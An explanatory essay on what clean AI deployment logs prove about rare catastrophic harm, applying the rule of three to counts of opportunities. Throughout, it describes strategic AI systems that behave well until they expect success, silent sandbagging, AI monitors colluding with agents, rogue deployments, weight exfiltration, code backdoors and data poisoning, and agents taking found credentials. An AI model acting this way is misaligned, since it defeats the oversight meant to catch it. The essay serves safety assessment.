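# How much evidence AI deployment logs give about catastrophic behaviour when chances to cause serious harm are rare

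## What a clean record of billions of interactions does and does not show

One argument for the safety of an AI system is that it has served billions of interactions without a catastrophe. Such a record looks attractive because deployment logs contain far more behaviour than any test. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* explains that an evaluation before release might cover thousands of examples, while a deployed model might process billions of queries every day, so the evaluation can easily miss a rare behaviour even where a single failure would be catastrophic.

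An interaction here is one logged conversation turn, tool call (an action an AI agent takes through software, such as running a command or sending a message) or agent run (everything from the user's instruction to the end of the task). A clean record is a log in which nobody found the kind of harm in question. Its value as evidence depends on how many interactions gave the model a chance to do that harm, which may be a very small share of the total.

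### The rule of three

Suppose a system has gone through n trials without a failure. If each trial has the same probability p of failure, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. A small p makes a clean run likely and a large p makes it unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np ≈ 3, and

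p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. The bound is 1% after 300 clean trials and 0.1% after 3,000. For 99% confidence, replacing 0.05 with 0.01 in the same steps gives a bound of 4.6/n.

The rule of three gives results very close to those of the exact formula. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) uses the exact formula to design tests for software that estimates the ages of shop customers. By that formula, showing that the failure rate is below 5% takes 58.4 trials without a failure, compared with 60 by the rule of three. The corresponding figures are 597.6 and 600 for a rate below 0.5%, and 1,496.3 and 1,500 for a rate below 0.2%.

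Doctors have relied on the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, during a boom in endoscopic surgery when some were claiming series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only a death rate above 3%, at 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but only more operations without a death would bring down that upper limit.

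All the calculations that follow assume one clearly defined kind of harm, one model version and independent trials. The harm must be defined because a record free of one harm may contain few chances for another. A new model version is a new system, so the old version's trials don't count towards its record. Runs of nearly the same task aren't independent, so a thousand of them are closer to one trial than to a thousand.

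Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, set out further conditions for software whose failure could endanger people. The probability of failure must stay constant, the operators must have detected every failure, and future inputs must follow the same distribution as past ones. AI logs may miss failures because a harm may surface long after the interaction that caused it, or never. Medical reviewers also worry about missed harms, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, how many patients the investigators studied, and for how long.

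### Splitting the rate in two

The number of patients can mislead if most of them could not have suffered the harm. Drug-safety specialists deal with a version of this problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule of three applies to subgroups as well as to whole trials, so the upper limit on the risk for one age group is calculated from the number of patients in that group. If a drug trial has 3,000 patients, 60 of them over eighty, and no cases of liver failure, the upper limit on the risk is 0.1% for patients in general but 5% for those over eighty. A doctor treating an eighty-five-year-old needs the 5% figure.

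With an AI system the subgroup that matters consists of opportunities. An opportunity is an interaction in which the system could in fact have caused harm of the stated severity, given its abilities, its access and the safeguards in place. Write q for the opportunity share, the fraction of all interactions that are opportunities, and p for the harm rate per opportunity, the probability that the system causes the harm when it has an opportunity. Then

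harm rate per interaction = q × p.

A model might have a clean record of one billion agent runs, of which 1,000 were opportunities, so the opportunity share q is one in a million. The rule of three gives an upper bound of three in a billion per run if all the runs count as trials, but 3/1,000, or 0.3%, per opportunity if only the opportunities count.

Both bounds are correct, and they agree with each other, since 0.3% of one in a million is three in a billion. The figure per run bounds how often this harm happens in this traffic, and it is the right one to use if opportunities will be equally common in future traffic. The figure per opportunity bounds how often the model causes the harm when it can. The figure per run is so low largely because opportunities are rare, so it does not measure the model's restraint.

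An upper bound of three in a billion is not obviously reassuring, even as a rate across all traffic, because a model at that bound would cause an average of three catastrophes in its next billion runs.

Automotive engineers split risk in the same way. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the methods behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams. For short-lived dangers, they multiply the rate at which a scenario occurs by the probability that the car behaves hazardously in it, and by the probabilities of a collision and of an injury. The first two factors correspond to q and p, except that the rate is per hour of driving instead of per interaction.

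One of their examples, with numbers simplified for illustration, is a tree falling into the gap between the car and the vehicle ahead. They put the rate at about six in a billion hours. The car does not react to falling trees, so the probability of hazardous behaviour is 1, but they accept the risk because the scenario is so rare. At that rate, a fleet could drive ten million hours in traffic jams with about a 94% chance of never meeting a falling tree. If it met none, its record would be the same as that of a fleet that braked perfectly for every tree.

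That decision was sound for falling trees, because the car does not affect how often they fall, but it would be a poor guide to how the car would perform in a forest.

Every row of the table assumes the same billion clean agent runs, and only the number of opportunities among them changes. The last rows use the exact formula because 3/n is a poor approximation when n is small.

| Opportunities in one billion agent runs | Opportunity share (q) | 95% upper bound on harm rate per opportunity (p) |
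|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000,000 | every run | 3 in a billion |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a thousand | 3 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.3% |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 3% |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 26% |
| 1 | 1 in a billion | 95% |
| 0 | none | no bound |

A headline of "a billion runs without a catastrophe" fits every row.

### The argument for counting opportunities

Laid out in premises, the argument runs as follows.

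1. The harm can happen only in an interaction that offers an opportunity for it.
2. An interaction without an opportunity would look the same whatever the system was disposed to do with one, so it gives no ground for distinguishing a safe system from a dangerous one.
3. Opportunities are a tiny share of traffic.
4. A clean record of N interactions therefore carries the weight of n = qN trials, not of N.

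If one AI system never causes the harm and another causes it in 1% of its opportunities, both are certain to produce a clean log entry on an agent run that offers no opportunity. Such entries therefore give no evidence about which kind of system produced them, even after 999,999,000 runs.

All the evidence comes from the other thousand runs, in which the system had a chance to do serious harm. Another billion runs without such a chance would add none. The dangerous system would get through each of the thousand without doing harm with probability 0.99, and through all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The clean record is therefore very strong evidence against a system that does the harm once in a hundred chances, but weak evidence against one that does it once in a thousand, which would produce the same record with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

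Clean logs are still substantial evidence if the system had a thousand real chances to cause a catastrophe and took none of them. More traffic adds to that evidence only if it brings more such chances.

Some of the premises are more secure than others. The premise that harm requires an opportunity is nearly true by definition, although people may disagree about where an opportunity starts and ends if the harm builds up over many small steps. The share of interactions that offer an opportunity for serious harm is an empirical question. It could differ by orders of magnitude between a chat service and a fleet of agents with access to live systems, and it may not be tiny for some products and some harms. Most of the dispute is over the claim that ordinary interactions are uninformative, because a system's behaviour when the stakes are low might be evidence of how it would behave when they are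 high.

The conclusion also treats all opportunities as equal, which they rarely are. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that failures of conventional software are random because its inputs arrive partly at random. This holds even though the software fails every time on an input that triggers a fault, which leads some engineers to infer that probability has no place in the analysis. Most of this applies to language models too, although they usually add randomness of their own, since the same prompt can produce different outputs. So p is an average over the kinds of opportunity that occurred in the traffic. If 990 of the thousand opportunities were of one easy kind, the record supports a tight bound for that kind but only a very loose one for the other ten. The effective sample size, which is the number of equally relevant, independent opportunities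 that would give as much evidence as the record does, can then be well below 1,000.

### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Engineers met the same problem in equipment that stands idle until something goes wrong. A nuclear reactor's protection system has to act when conditions in the reactor become dangerous, and engineers call each such occasion a demand. They set the system's reliability requirement per demand, whereas the requirement for an aircraft's flight-control system, which works throughout the flight, is set per hour. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives examples of both. For the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the requirement was a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand. For flight control it might be 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

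IEC 61508, an international standard for safety functions in electrical and electronic systems, including those that use software, builds this distinction into its ratings. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, summarise it as measuring failures per use for parts used infrequently and failures per hour for parts in continuous operation. Werling and colleagues note that the dividing line is once a year. The standard treats a function with more frequent demands much like one in constant use.

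The standard calls these ratings safety integrity levels. They run from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. The next table shows how much failure-free experience Ladkin and Littlewood calculate is needed for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below each level's upper limit. Their figures again follow the rule of three.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
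|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

A shutdown system that goes ten years without a single demand accumulates about 88,000 hours of service and no failures. A system in perfect order would have that record, but so would one whose cable was cut on the first day. With no demands, the record puts no bound on the probability that the system will fail when one comes. Time does not appear in the mathematics of failures per demand, as *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out.

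For hardware, idle time is slightly worse than uninformative because faults can develop unseen between tests. The standard describes the failure probability of a periodically tested system as a saw-tooth curve, lowest just after a test and highest just before the next. A model's weights do not wear out, so this part of the precedent does not apply to models.

Ladkin and Littlewood use a household fuse as an example of a device with both kinds of function. It carries current continuously, and it breaks the circuit when the current is too high. Years of carrying current do not show that the fuse will melt when it should. Similarly, an AI agent's record of completing a billion tasks shows that it is very good at completing tasks, but not how it would act when it had a rare chance to cause serious harm.

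Ladkin and Littlewood describe a case in which the correct formula is applied to the wrong count. A client wants to run critical software at level 3 on an existing operating system, and has logs of around 100 million failure-free hours, more than the 30 million the table requires. Ladkin and Littlewood reject the inference because a trial here is a complete run of the operating system from start-up to shut-down, with every input in sequence, and almost no such sequence will have occurred twice. The calculation would hold only if future use had an identical distribution of inputs, and they cannot see how anyone would show that in practice.

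Read strictly, their condition would rule out nearly every bound from a language model's logs, including the 0.3% bound. That is probably too strict for most decisions about AI systems, where the alternative to an imperfect number is often no number. But one of their cases shows why they insist on it. The developers of a moderately critical application had deliberately avoided any dependence on satellite positioning signals, and they assured its assessors that it had none. When the assessors jammed the signals, the software soon stopped working as intended. No amount of earlier operation with the signals present would have revealed this dependence.

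If each of the billion agent runs in the running example counted as a demand, the record would contain more than 30,000 times the 30,000 clean demands required for level 4. With 1,000 demands, it clears the 300 required for level 2 but falls short of the 3,000 for level 3. This comparison shows only how much the choice of unit changes the result. IEC 61508 has no rating for a language model's willingness to cause a catastrophe, and a count alone would not earn any system a rating.

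Engineers can identify demands on a plant's shutdown system from its instruments, because a demand occurs when a temperature or pressure crosses a set limit. Opportunities for an AI agent to cause serious harm are harder to count because no single reading in its log identifies them. Whether a given run was an opportunity depends on what the model was able to do, what it had access to and what would have stopped it. Somebody has to work that out before calculating a rate of harm per opportunity.

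## Deciding what counts as an opportunity for serious harm

Two people who read the same log will count different numbers of opportunities unless they first agree on a test for one. The test has to work on a single interaction, and the answer must not depend on what the system went on to do. An interaction is an opportunity for a given harm if it meets all five of these conditions:

1. Ability: the system could have carried out the steps that lead to the harm.
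2. Access: it had, or could have obtained, the tools, permissions and information for those steps.
3. Severity: the result would have reached a threshold that the assessor set beforehand.
4. Irreversibility: nobody could have undone the damage in time.
5. No effective safeguard: no filter, monitor, permission check or human reviewer would have stopped the harm.

A strategic system is one that behaves well when misbehaving would gain it nothing and misbehaves when it expects to succeed. For such a system the list needs two more conditions:

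6. Notice: the system identified the chance.
7. Expectation: it expected to succeed.

Most of these are matters of degree. In an essay series on how to solve the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls an AI's option dangerous if it has a non-trivial probability of success. To count opportunities, an assessor has to choose a number for "non-trivial". Suppose a model would manage a particular break-in once in twenty tries, and a monitor would catch nine attempts in ten. The break-in would then succeed undetected in about 0.5% of attempts, so the run would count as an opportunity if the threshold were 0.1% but not if it were 1%. The threshold should be lower for worse harms.

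Assessors also need a numerical threshold for severity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, uses "catastrophic" in its plain sense, to mean existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Nobody could sort agent runs by that standard. Deaths, money lost or people left without electricity are easier to check. Harm that works through some later event is harder to grade. For sabotage by AI models, Anthropic gives priority to cases that could raise the probability of a global catastrophe by half or more. Logs don't show that increase, so an assessor would have to use something visible instead, such as a false result in a safety test used to decide whether a model is fit for release.

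If a safeguard stops an attempt to cause serious harm, the record is still clean in the strict sense that no harm occurred. But the attempt is probably the most informative entry in the log, so anyone who cites a clean record as evidence of safety should also report stopped attempts.

### Means, motive and opportunity

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) applies the detective's trio of means, motive and opportunity to the models that AI companies use internally, often for weeks or months before release. Means is the technical capability to cause harm, including covertly. Motive is the inclination to cause it. Opportunity is the chance to cause it undetected, given the access controls, monitoring and other safeguards.

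Delaney and colleagues define "opportunity" more broadly than the checklist does. By their definition, an agent with administrator rights and no monitor has an opportunity even if the model is too weak to do any damage. The checklist requires both means and opportunity in their sense, so p, the harm rate per opportunity, measures motive, at least where the harm would be deliberate. They expect arguments from a lack of means to weaken as models improve, and arguments about motive to become the most important in the long run.

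METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, devised the framework. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applies the framework to agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The harm it considers is a rogue deployment, in which agents keep running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures. The same agent run could therefore be an opportunity for a small rogue deployment but not for a robust one, so a count of opportunities would mean little unless it specified which kind of deployment it covered.

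Some of the evidence that Delaney and colleagues want companies to report would help determine whether the conditions on access and safeguards are met. It includes what privileges a model has when it runs commands, how much of its code goes into production without human review, whether it can increase its own access, and what share of known bad behaviours the monitors flag. The most direct evidence comes from tests in which a model deliberately tries to get past all the controls at once, since its success rate shows how much opportunity the controls leave.

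If the monitor is an AI model, its trustworthiness matters as well as its accuracy. Carlsmith describes a monitor that colludes with the agent it watches and approves behaviour it can tell is harmful. Copies of one model are likely to share their faults. A second copy may be a good safeguard against accidental mistakes by the first but a poor one against deliberate harm, so an assessor could accept it when counting opportunities for accidents but not when counting opportunities for sabotage.

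### Dangerous inputs

Carlsmith's term "dangerous input" is also close in meaning to "opportunity". It refers to a situation in which successful rogue behaviour is a genuine option for an AI. Rogue behaviour means seeking power in ways the AI's designers did not intend. He uses the term in an argument about whether good behaviour in safe situations will carry over to dangerous ones, but it works as a definition here too. "Input" covers the AI's whole situation, including its tools, environment and history as well as the text it receives.

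The text of a log may not be enough to identify a dangerous input. Carlsmith points out that when oversight is scarce, inputs that are otherwise alike can be dangerous or safe depending on whether they are overseen. Suppose a company has enough reviewers to check one agent run in ten before it takes effect, and the reviewers stop every harmful act they see. Of 1,000 runs that meet every other condition for an opportunity, the 900 unchecked runs are opportunities, and only the reviewers' records identify them.

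The count of dangerous inputs includes those a model receives before release. For example, a training environment might give a model the option of copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to an outside computer. With enough oversight, a deployed model might never receive a dangerous input.

As a model's abilities grow, more of its inputs become dangerous. Carlsmith's extreme example is a superintelligence so good at manipulation that almost any extended exchange with a human would be risky. In less extreme cases, a run that gave one model no opportunity for serious harm may give its successor one, even with the same tools and request. Somebody therefore has to reclassify the interactions for each new version, even if nothing else about the product has changed.

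New tools have the same effect. Adding even one can greatly change the count of opportunities, for example if it can transfer money. Delaney and colleagues would not require a new risk report each time a developer adds a single tool, although they warn that small changes add up. That seems reasonable for risk reports, but the count may need revising after a single addition.

### What the system takes to be a chance

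A strategic AI system acts on the opportunities it believes it has, which may differ from the ones its designers would list. Carlsmith treats an AI's options as depending on its capabilities, its environment and its model of the world, and that model can be wrong or incomplete. The system might never consider a path that its designers worry about, or it might find one that they overlooked. It might also hold back because it wrongly believes that a monitor is running.

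Here, a system "notices" a chance to cause harm if its planning takes the harmful course of action into account. The term implies nothing about consciousness. The table shows what we can learn from each combination of fact and belief.

| | The system took it for a chance | The system did not |
|---|---|---|
| Harm was possible | What it does with a real chance | Whether it causes the harm by accident |
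| Harm was not possible | What it would attempt | Nothing about this harm |

A staged opportunity is a test scenario built to look like a real chance to cause harm. It is meant to make the system believe it can cause harm when it can't. Such a case can be good evidence, but it isn't a real opportunity and doesn't belong in the count from the logs.

"Expecting to succeed" is shorthand for several considerations. Carlsmith argues that whether going rogue is rational for an AI depends on its chance of success, what it would gain, what it would have to do along the way, how bad failure would be and how good its best alternative is. He notes that an AI can ignore how bad failure would be only if it can seize power easily. In the same way, a person who might get away with robbing a shop still has to consider the risk of prison.

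An AI may also pass up a real chance to cause serious harm because it expects a better one later. A run in which an attempt would have a 5% chance of success can therefore meet the first five conditions, and a strategic AI might still choose to wait. Good behaviour in a thousand such runs is weak evidence about what the AI would do with a 95% chance. It would help to record a rough probability of success for each opportunity and report results separately for those with the highest probabilities.

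The hardest conditions to check are whether a model noticed an opportunity to cause harm and what it expected. Its written reasoning sometimes mentions such an opportunity, but the lack of a mention doesn't prove that the model missed it. Anthropic warns, for example, that a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without writing anything about it when the context makes both the incentive and the best method obvious.

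### Three routes to harm

The conditions that apply depend on whether the harm would come from an accident, from the system helping a malicious user, or from a deliberate act by the system.

| Route | Who intends the harm | What ability means | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Nobody | A plausible mistake would be enough | None |
| Help for a malicious user | The user | The system adds something that the user could not easily get elsewhere | The user can complete the remaining steps |
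| Deliberate act | The system | The system can carry out the plan and, where necessary, hide it | The system notices the chance and expects to succeed |

A weak model with administrator rights can delete a database as thoroughly as a strong one, and is more likely to do so by mistake. Authorities differ on whether to count such accidents. Delaney and colleagues exclude failures caused by a lack of ability, such as faulty code on a task that was too hard. Anthropic includes inadvertent harm in its definition of sabotage, and it considers causes ranging from the persistent pursuit of dangerous goals to innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. An assessor who borrows either list of harms should check whether it counts accidental harm.

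When the possible harm is helping a malicious user, the log lacks much of the information needed to decide whether a request was an opportunity for serious harm. A toxicology student and a would-be poisoner may type the same question, but it is an opportunity only if it comes from the poisoner and he could obtain the materials and carry out the remaining steps. The user's skill also affects how much help is enough. Anthropic distinguishes individuals or small groups who might make known chemical or biological weapons from better-resourced teams who might make new ones. Basic guidance might be useful to the first group but not to the second.

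Since logs rarely reveal intent, it may be most practical to count every request that would be dangerous if the user meant harm, and to estimate separately how many users do. Here p, the probability that the system gives the help, depends on how well the system refuses and how well the filters work, and may have little to do with any goals the system has. Partly for this reason, Carlsmith sets misuse aside as a separate threat, so a list of dangerous inputs in his sense would leave out most of these requests.

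A single interaction can be an opportunity for one kind of serious harm but not others. Suppose an agent can edit a hospital's patient records but has no connection to the outside world, and a trustworthy employee is giving it instructions. A careless command could erase allergy warnings, so the run is an opportunity for a fatal accident. It is not an opportunity for the agent to help a malicious user or copy itself to an outside computer. A thousand clean runs of this kind would support a bound on the rate of such accidents, but not on the rate of model theft.

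### Ready-made classes of harm

An assessor can start from an existing list of harms. Anthropic describes eight pathways by which its model Claude Opus 4.6 might contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. It also rates how often the model would have to misbehave on each pathway, and how complex its hardest actions would be. These ratings help an assessor choose the unit of interaction. The units suggested in the last column are based on the ratings but are not Anthropic's.

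| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Unit for one opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | High | Low | Whole research project |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | One agent run on an influential experiment |
| Planting code backdoors for future misaligned models | Low | High | One agent run that changes security-relevant code |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Moderate | Moderate | Whole data-generation job |
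| Escaping with its own weights and operating independently | Low | High | One agent run with a route to the weights |
| Persistent rogue deployment inside the company | Moderate | High | The whole period in which it could start and run unseen |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Depends on the method |
| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | All the advice that feeds into one decision |

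The ratings matter in cases such as data poisoning, where, according to Anthropic, the model would need to corrupt much more data than it can produce in a single transcript. A transcript with one suspicious training example could be part of an opportunity but would not be a whole one.

The list suits Anthropic, whose research depends heavily on AI agents and which expects a substantial share of the sabotage risk to come from use within the company. An assessor of a medical chatbot or a payments agent would need other classes. Anthropic claims that these pathways, and others with similar causes and remedies, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk, but it doesn't claim that the list is complete. Anyone who adopts the list should add a class for opportunities that fit none of the eight, and treat growth in that class as a sign that the list needs revising.

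### Hard cases

Not every irreversible tool call is an opportunity for serious harm. If an agent sends a meeting reminder to the wrong colleague, nobody can unsend the email, but the harm is far below any sensible threshold, so the interaction does not count. A run with the same tool would count if the agent had a whole city's address list and nobody checked its messages, because it could then send a false evacuation order. Whether a run counts depends on the worst email the agent could have sent in that run, whatever it actually sent.

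Severe damage can also be reversible. Deleting a company's accounts does little lasting harm if a tested backup exists. Whether damage can be undone often depends on how soon somebody discovers it. Anthropic expects it could reverse most of the harm from targeted sabotage of its research if it caught the sabotage reasonably quickly. An assessor therefore needs to estimate how long discovery would take before deciding that the harm would have been reversible.

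Suppose engineers run an agent in a sandbox, a test environment that they believe is cut off from real systems, but somebody has left working credentials for a live server inside it. This counts as an opportunity if the agent could have used the credentials to do serious harm, because the definition depends on what the agent could actually do, whatever the engineers believed. In 2026, agents reached real systems during several tests that were supposed to be isolated, so the log that the assessor searches should include test runs.

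The agent's belief about whether the server is real affects whether any damage would be deliberate or accidental. If the agent planned as though the server were fake, damage would be closer to an accident than to a deliberate attack. A run in which it then left the server alone is a trial for accidents, but gives the assessor little evidence about what the agent would do to a server it believed was real. If the agent treated the server as real and left it alone, the run is evidence of restraint.

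Other harms build up from many small actions. In diffuse sandbagging, a model would occasionally introduce a bug or make an unpromising suggestion, none of which would do serious damage alone. No single tool call would meet the severity condition, so counting by tool call would give zero opportunities. The unit has to be the whole campaign, meaning all the actions that together could cause the harm.

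When a harm takes many actions to carry out, a log contains far fewer opportunities for it than actions. Suppose a model has worked on 40 safety research projects, each with 20,000 tool calls. The log contains 800,000 tool calls, but if the harm requires steady underperformance throughout a project, it contains only 40 trials. If none of them shows any sign of sabotage, the 95% upper bound is about 7% per project. Wrongly counting each tool call as a trial would give a bound of about four in a million. If the sabotage would have to extend over all 40 projects, the log contains only one trial.

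It is also hard to certify that a campaign contained no sabotage. Each act of sabotage would look like an ordinary mistake, so the assessor would have to show that mistakes were no more common in safety work than in other work. Anthropic is not confident that it could detect sandbagging from such comparisons, because research areas differ so much in difficulty.

An agent can also create a chance for itself. It might start with no access to a payroll system and find an administrator's password in an old file. If the run counts as an opportunity only when the agent goes looking for the password, the definition depends on the agent's behaviour, which distorts the count. Suppose the password was within reach in 10,000 runs, and the agent took it in ten of them but did no harm afterwards. Counting only those ten as opportunities gives an upper bound of 26% on the rate of harm and discards the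 9,990 runs in which the agent could have taken the password but left it alone. It is better to count all 10,000 as opportunities and report the ten thefts separately as a serious warning. The checklist therefore covers access the system could have obtained as well as access it already had.

Finally, a system may not notice a chance to cause serious harm. Carlsmith observes that an AI's search over possible plans may miss a rogue option, even one the AI would have preferred had it come up. Such a run still counts as an opportunity for an accident, but it gives no evidence about whether the system would deliberately take a chance it noticed. It also stops being a fair guide to later behaviour once a more observant version replaces the system. Where nobody can tell whether the system noticed, the assessor can report the count with and without the doubtful runs.

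### A broad definition or a narrow one

Each condition added to the definition leaves fewer trials, but the remaining ones are more relevant. The table starts with one billion clean agent runs and shows how many remain as the definition narrows. The counts are invented, but a fall of this size is plausible when severe harm is rare.

| An opportunity is an agent run in which... | Number in the log | 95% upper bound on p |
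|---|---|---|
| the agent could change a live system | 1,000,000 | 3 in a million |
| a change could also have caused severe, irreversible harm | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| no safeguard would have stopped it | 100 | 3% |
| there is good reason to think the agent noticed the chance and expected to succeed | 10 | 26% |

The bound on harm per run is about three in a billion in every row, so the definition of an opportunity matters only to someone who needs the rate of harm per opportunity.

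The case for a broad definition is that it uses more of the data and requires less judgement. An engineer can check whether an agent had permission to change a live system, but two experts may disagree about whether the agent expected to succeed. If the system is no more likely to cause harm in serious cases than in mild ones, the extra trials also provide useful evidence about the serious cases.

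But that condition is in doubt with a strategic system. If a broad definition counts a million easy trials, readers may take the bound of three in a million to apply to chances to cause catastrophe, even though almost none of the trials offered one. Including runs that were not real chances makes the bound too low, so the system looks safer than the evidence warrants. If some real chances are left out, the bound is too high, which is usually the better mistake in a safety claim. The narrow figure should therefore be the main one, with the broader figures beside it so that readers can see how much each condition changes the result.

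A narrow definition is not always cautious, though. If it omits a kind of opportunity that nobody thought of, the bound doesn't apply to that kind. Investigators should therefore search every interaction for the harm, including those the definition excludes. A single case in an excluded interaction would show that the definition is wrong.

### Fixing the definition in advance

The assessor has to write down the definition of an opportunity before anyone looks at the results. A 95% upper bound comes from a procedure that would give a correct bound at least 95% of the time across the many logs that could have been recorded. That figure holds only if the assessor would have followed the same procedure, including the same definition, whatever the log contained.

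Suppose a log holds 300 opportunities and the system caused the harm in one. The 95% upper bound on p is then about 1.6%. An assessor might later decide that the harmful run was never an opportunity, because a very alert administrator could have reversed the damage. That leaves 299 harmless trials, and the bound falls to 1%. An assessor who could exclude every failure this way would always end up with a clean record. Even if the exclusion is correct, the assessor has judged failures more strictly than successes unless the 299 harmless runs were examined with the same suspicion.

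A clean but short record creates the opposite temptation. Someone with ten clean trials and a bound of 26% has an obvious motive to reclassify another 990 runs as opportunities, because that would lower the bound.

People who classify the runs can avoid both problems by reading each log only up to the point where the system could have acted, so that they decide whether it was an opportunity without knowing what happened next. The definition will still need revision, since early logs are bound to contain cases that nobody foresaw. Revisions are harmless if the assessor makes them on a trial sample and leaves that sample out of the final count. The assessor also needs to explain any exclusions. Delaney and colleagues make this a standard for risk reports, because readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment.

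For an agent that maintains customers' databases, a written definition might specify the harm as the permanent loss of records that at least 10,000 people depend on for medical care. Each agent run, from the first instruction to the end of the task, would be counted separately. A run is an opportunity for an accident if a single plausible wrong command would destroy the records, no working backup exists, and the permission checks would allow the command. It is also an opportunity for a deliberate act if those conditions hold, the agent had information showing that the records were real and had no backup, and testers using the same model with the same access succeeded in destroying such records in at least one attempt in a hundred. Two people applying this definition to the same log could count nearly the same number of opportunities.

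## Counting the opportunities in the logs

AI companies publish how many people use their products, and occasionally how much text those products process. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, about a third more than in February, according to OpenAI figures in Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on an earnings call that the company's assistant, Gemini, has a billion users, and that the interfaces through which developers use Google's own models now process 32 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*. That is about 46 trillion tokens a day.

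Counts of users and tokens don't measure the number of interactions, because one user may send a single message a week and another a thousand, and an agent run may take a few hundred tokens or several million. A count of messages comes closer, but the available one is older. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, citing company figures, reports that ChatGPT's users were sending more than 3 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when it had about 700 million weekly users. That is about 30 messages per user per week. If that rate has held, 1.2 billion users now send about 5 billion messages a day, or a billion roughly every five hours.

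The total, N, is easy to get. The opportunity share, q, is much harder, because somebody has to look at what the interactions contained. q can also change while N stays the same. OpenAI gave its December figures while widening access to Dots, an agent that carries out tasks on a computer and in connected apps. A user who switches from asking for advice about a spreadsheet to letting an agent edit it adds nothing to the count of users, but gives the system more chances to do damage.

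### Anthropic's study of a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the data needed to estimate q for agents. It covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made in late 2025 and early 2026 through the company's public API, which other businesses use to build products with its models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field made up more than a few per cent.

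Claude, Anthropic's own model, read each call in context, including the developer's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point, and rated its risk from 1 to 10. A score of 1 meant that the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Claude also rated autonomy from 1 (following explicit human instructions) to 10 (operating independently). Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged both scores within each cluster.

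Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each score and relied on its general judgement, so that the ratings could reflect considerations nobody had thought to list. It treats the ratings as a way to compare actions. A call rated 6 is riskier than one rated 3, but a 6 doesn't correspond to a particular probability or amount of damage. An assessor therefore can't choose a score and count every call rated above it as an opportunity.

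The yes-or-no judgements are more useful for counting. Claude judged only 0.8% of the actions to be irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

The figures for human involvement are probably too high. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's labels by hand, the "no human involved" labels were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes labelled calls as involving a human when none was involved. A transcript can contain the words of a person who isn't directing the agent, for instance when the agent is moderating users' messages. Anthropic therefore treats these estimates as upper bounds.

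The table gives the clusters that Anthropic lists as examples of high average risk.

| What the agents were doing | Mean risk | Mean autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building backdoors to steal API keys, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Responding to fires and giving fire safety information | 3.6 | 5.2 |
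| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest actions were tests. The agents building backdoors may well have been taking part in security evaluations, but an assessor can rarely tell from a single call whether the system at the other end is live. Anthropic also could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered went through. If an assessor mistakes tests in which the model behaved well for real opportunities, the count of opportunities will be too high and the bound too low. Building a backdoor is bad behaviour, though, so the record may not be clean unless someone establishes that those calls came from tests.

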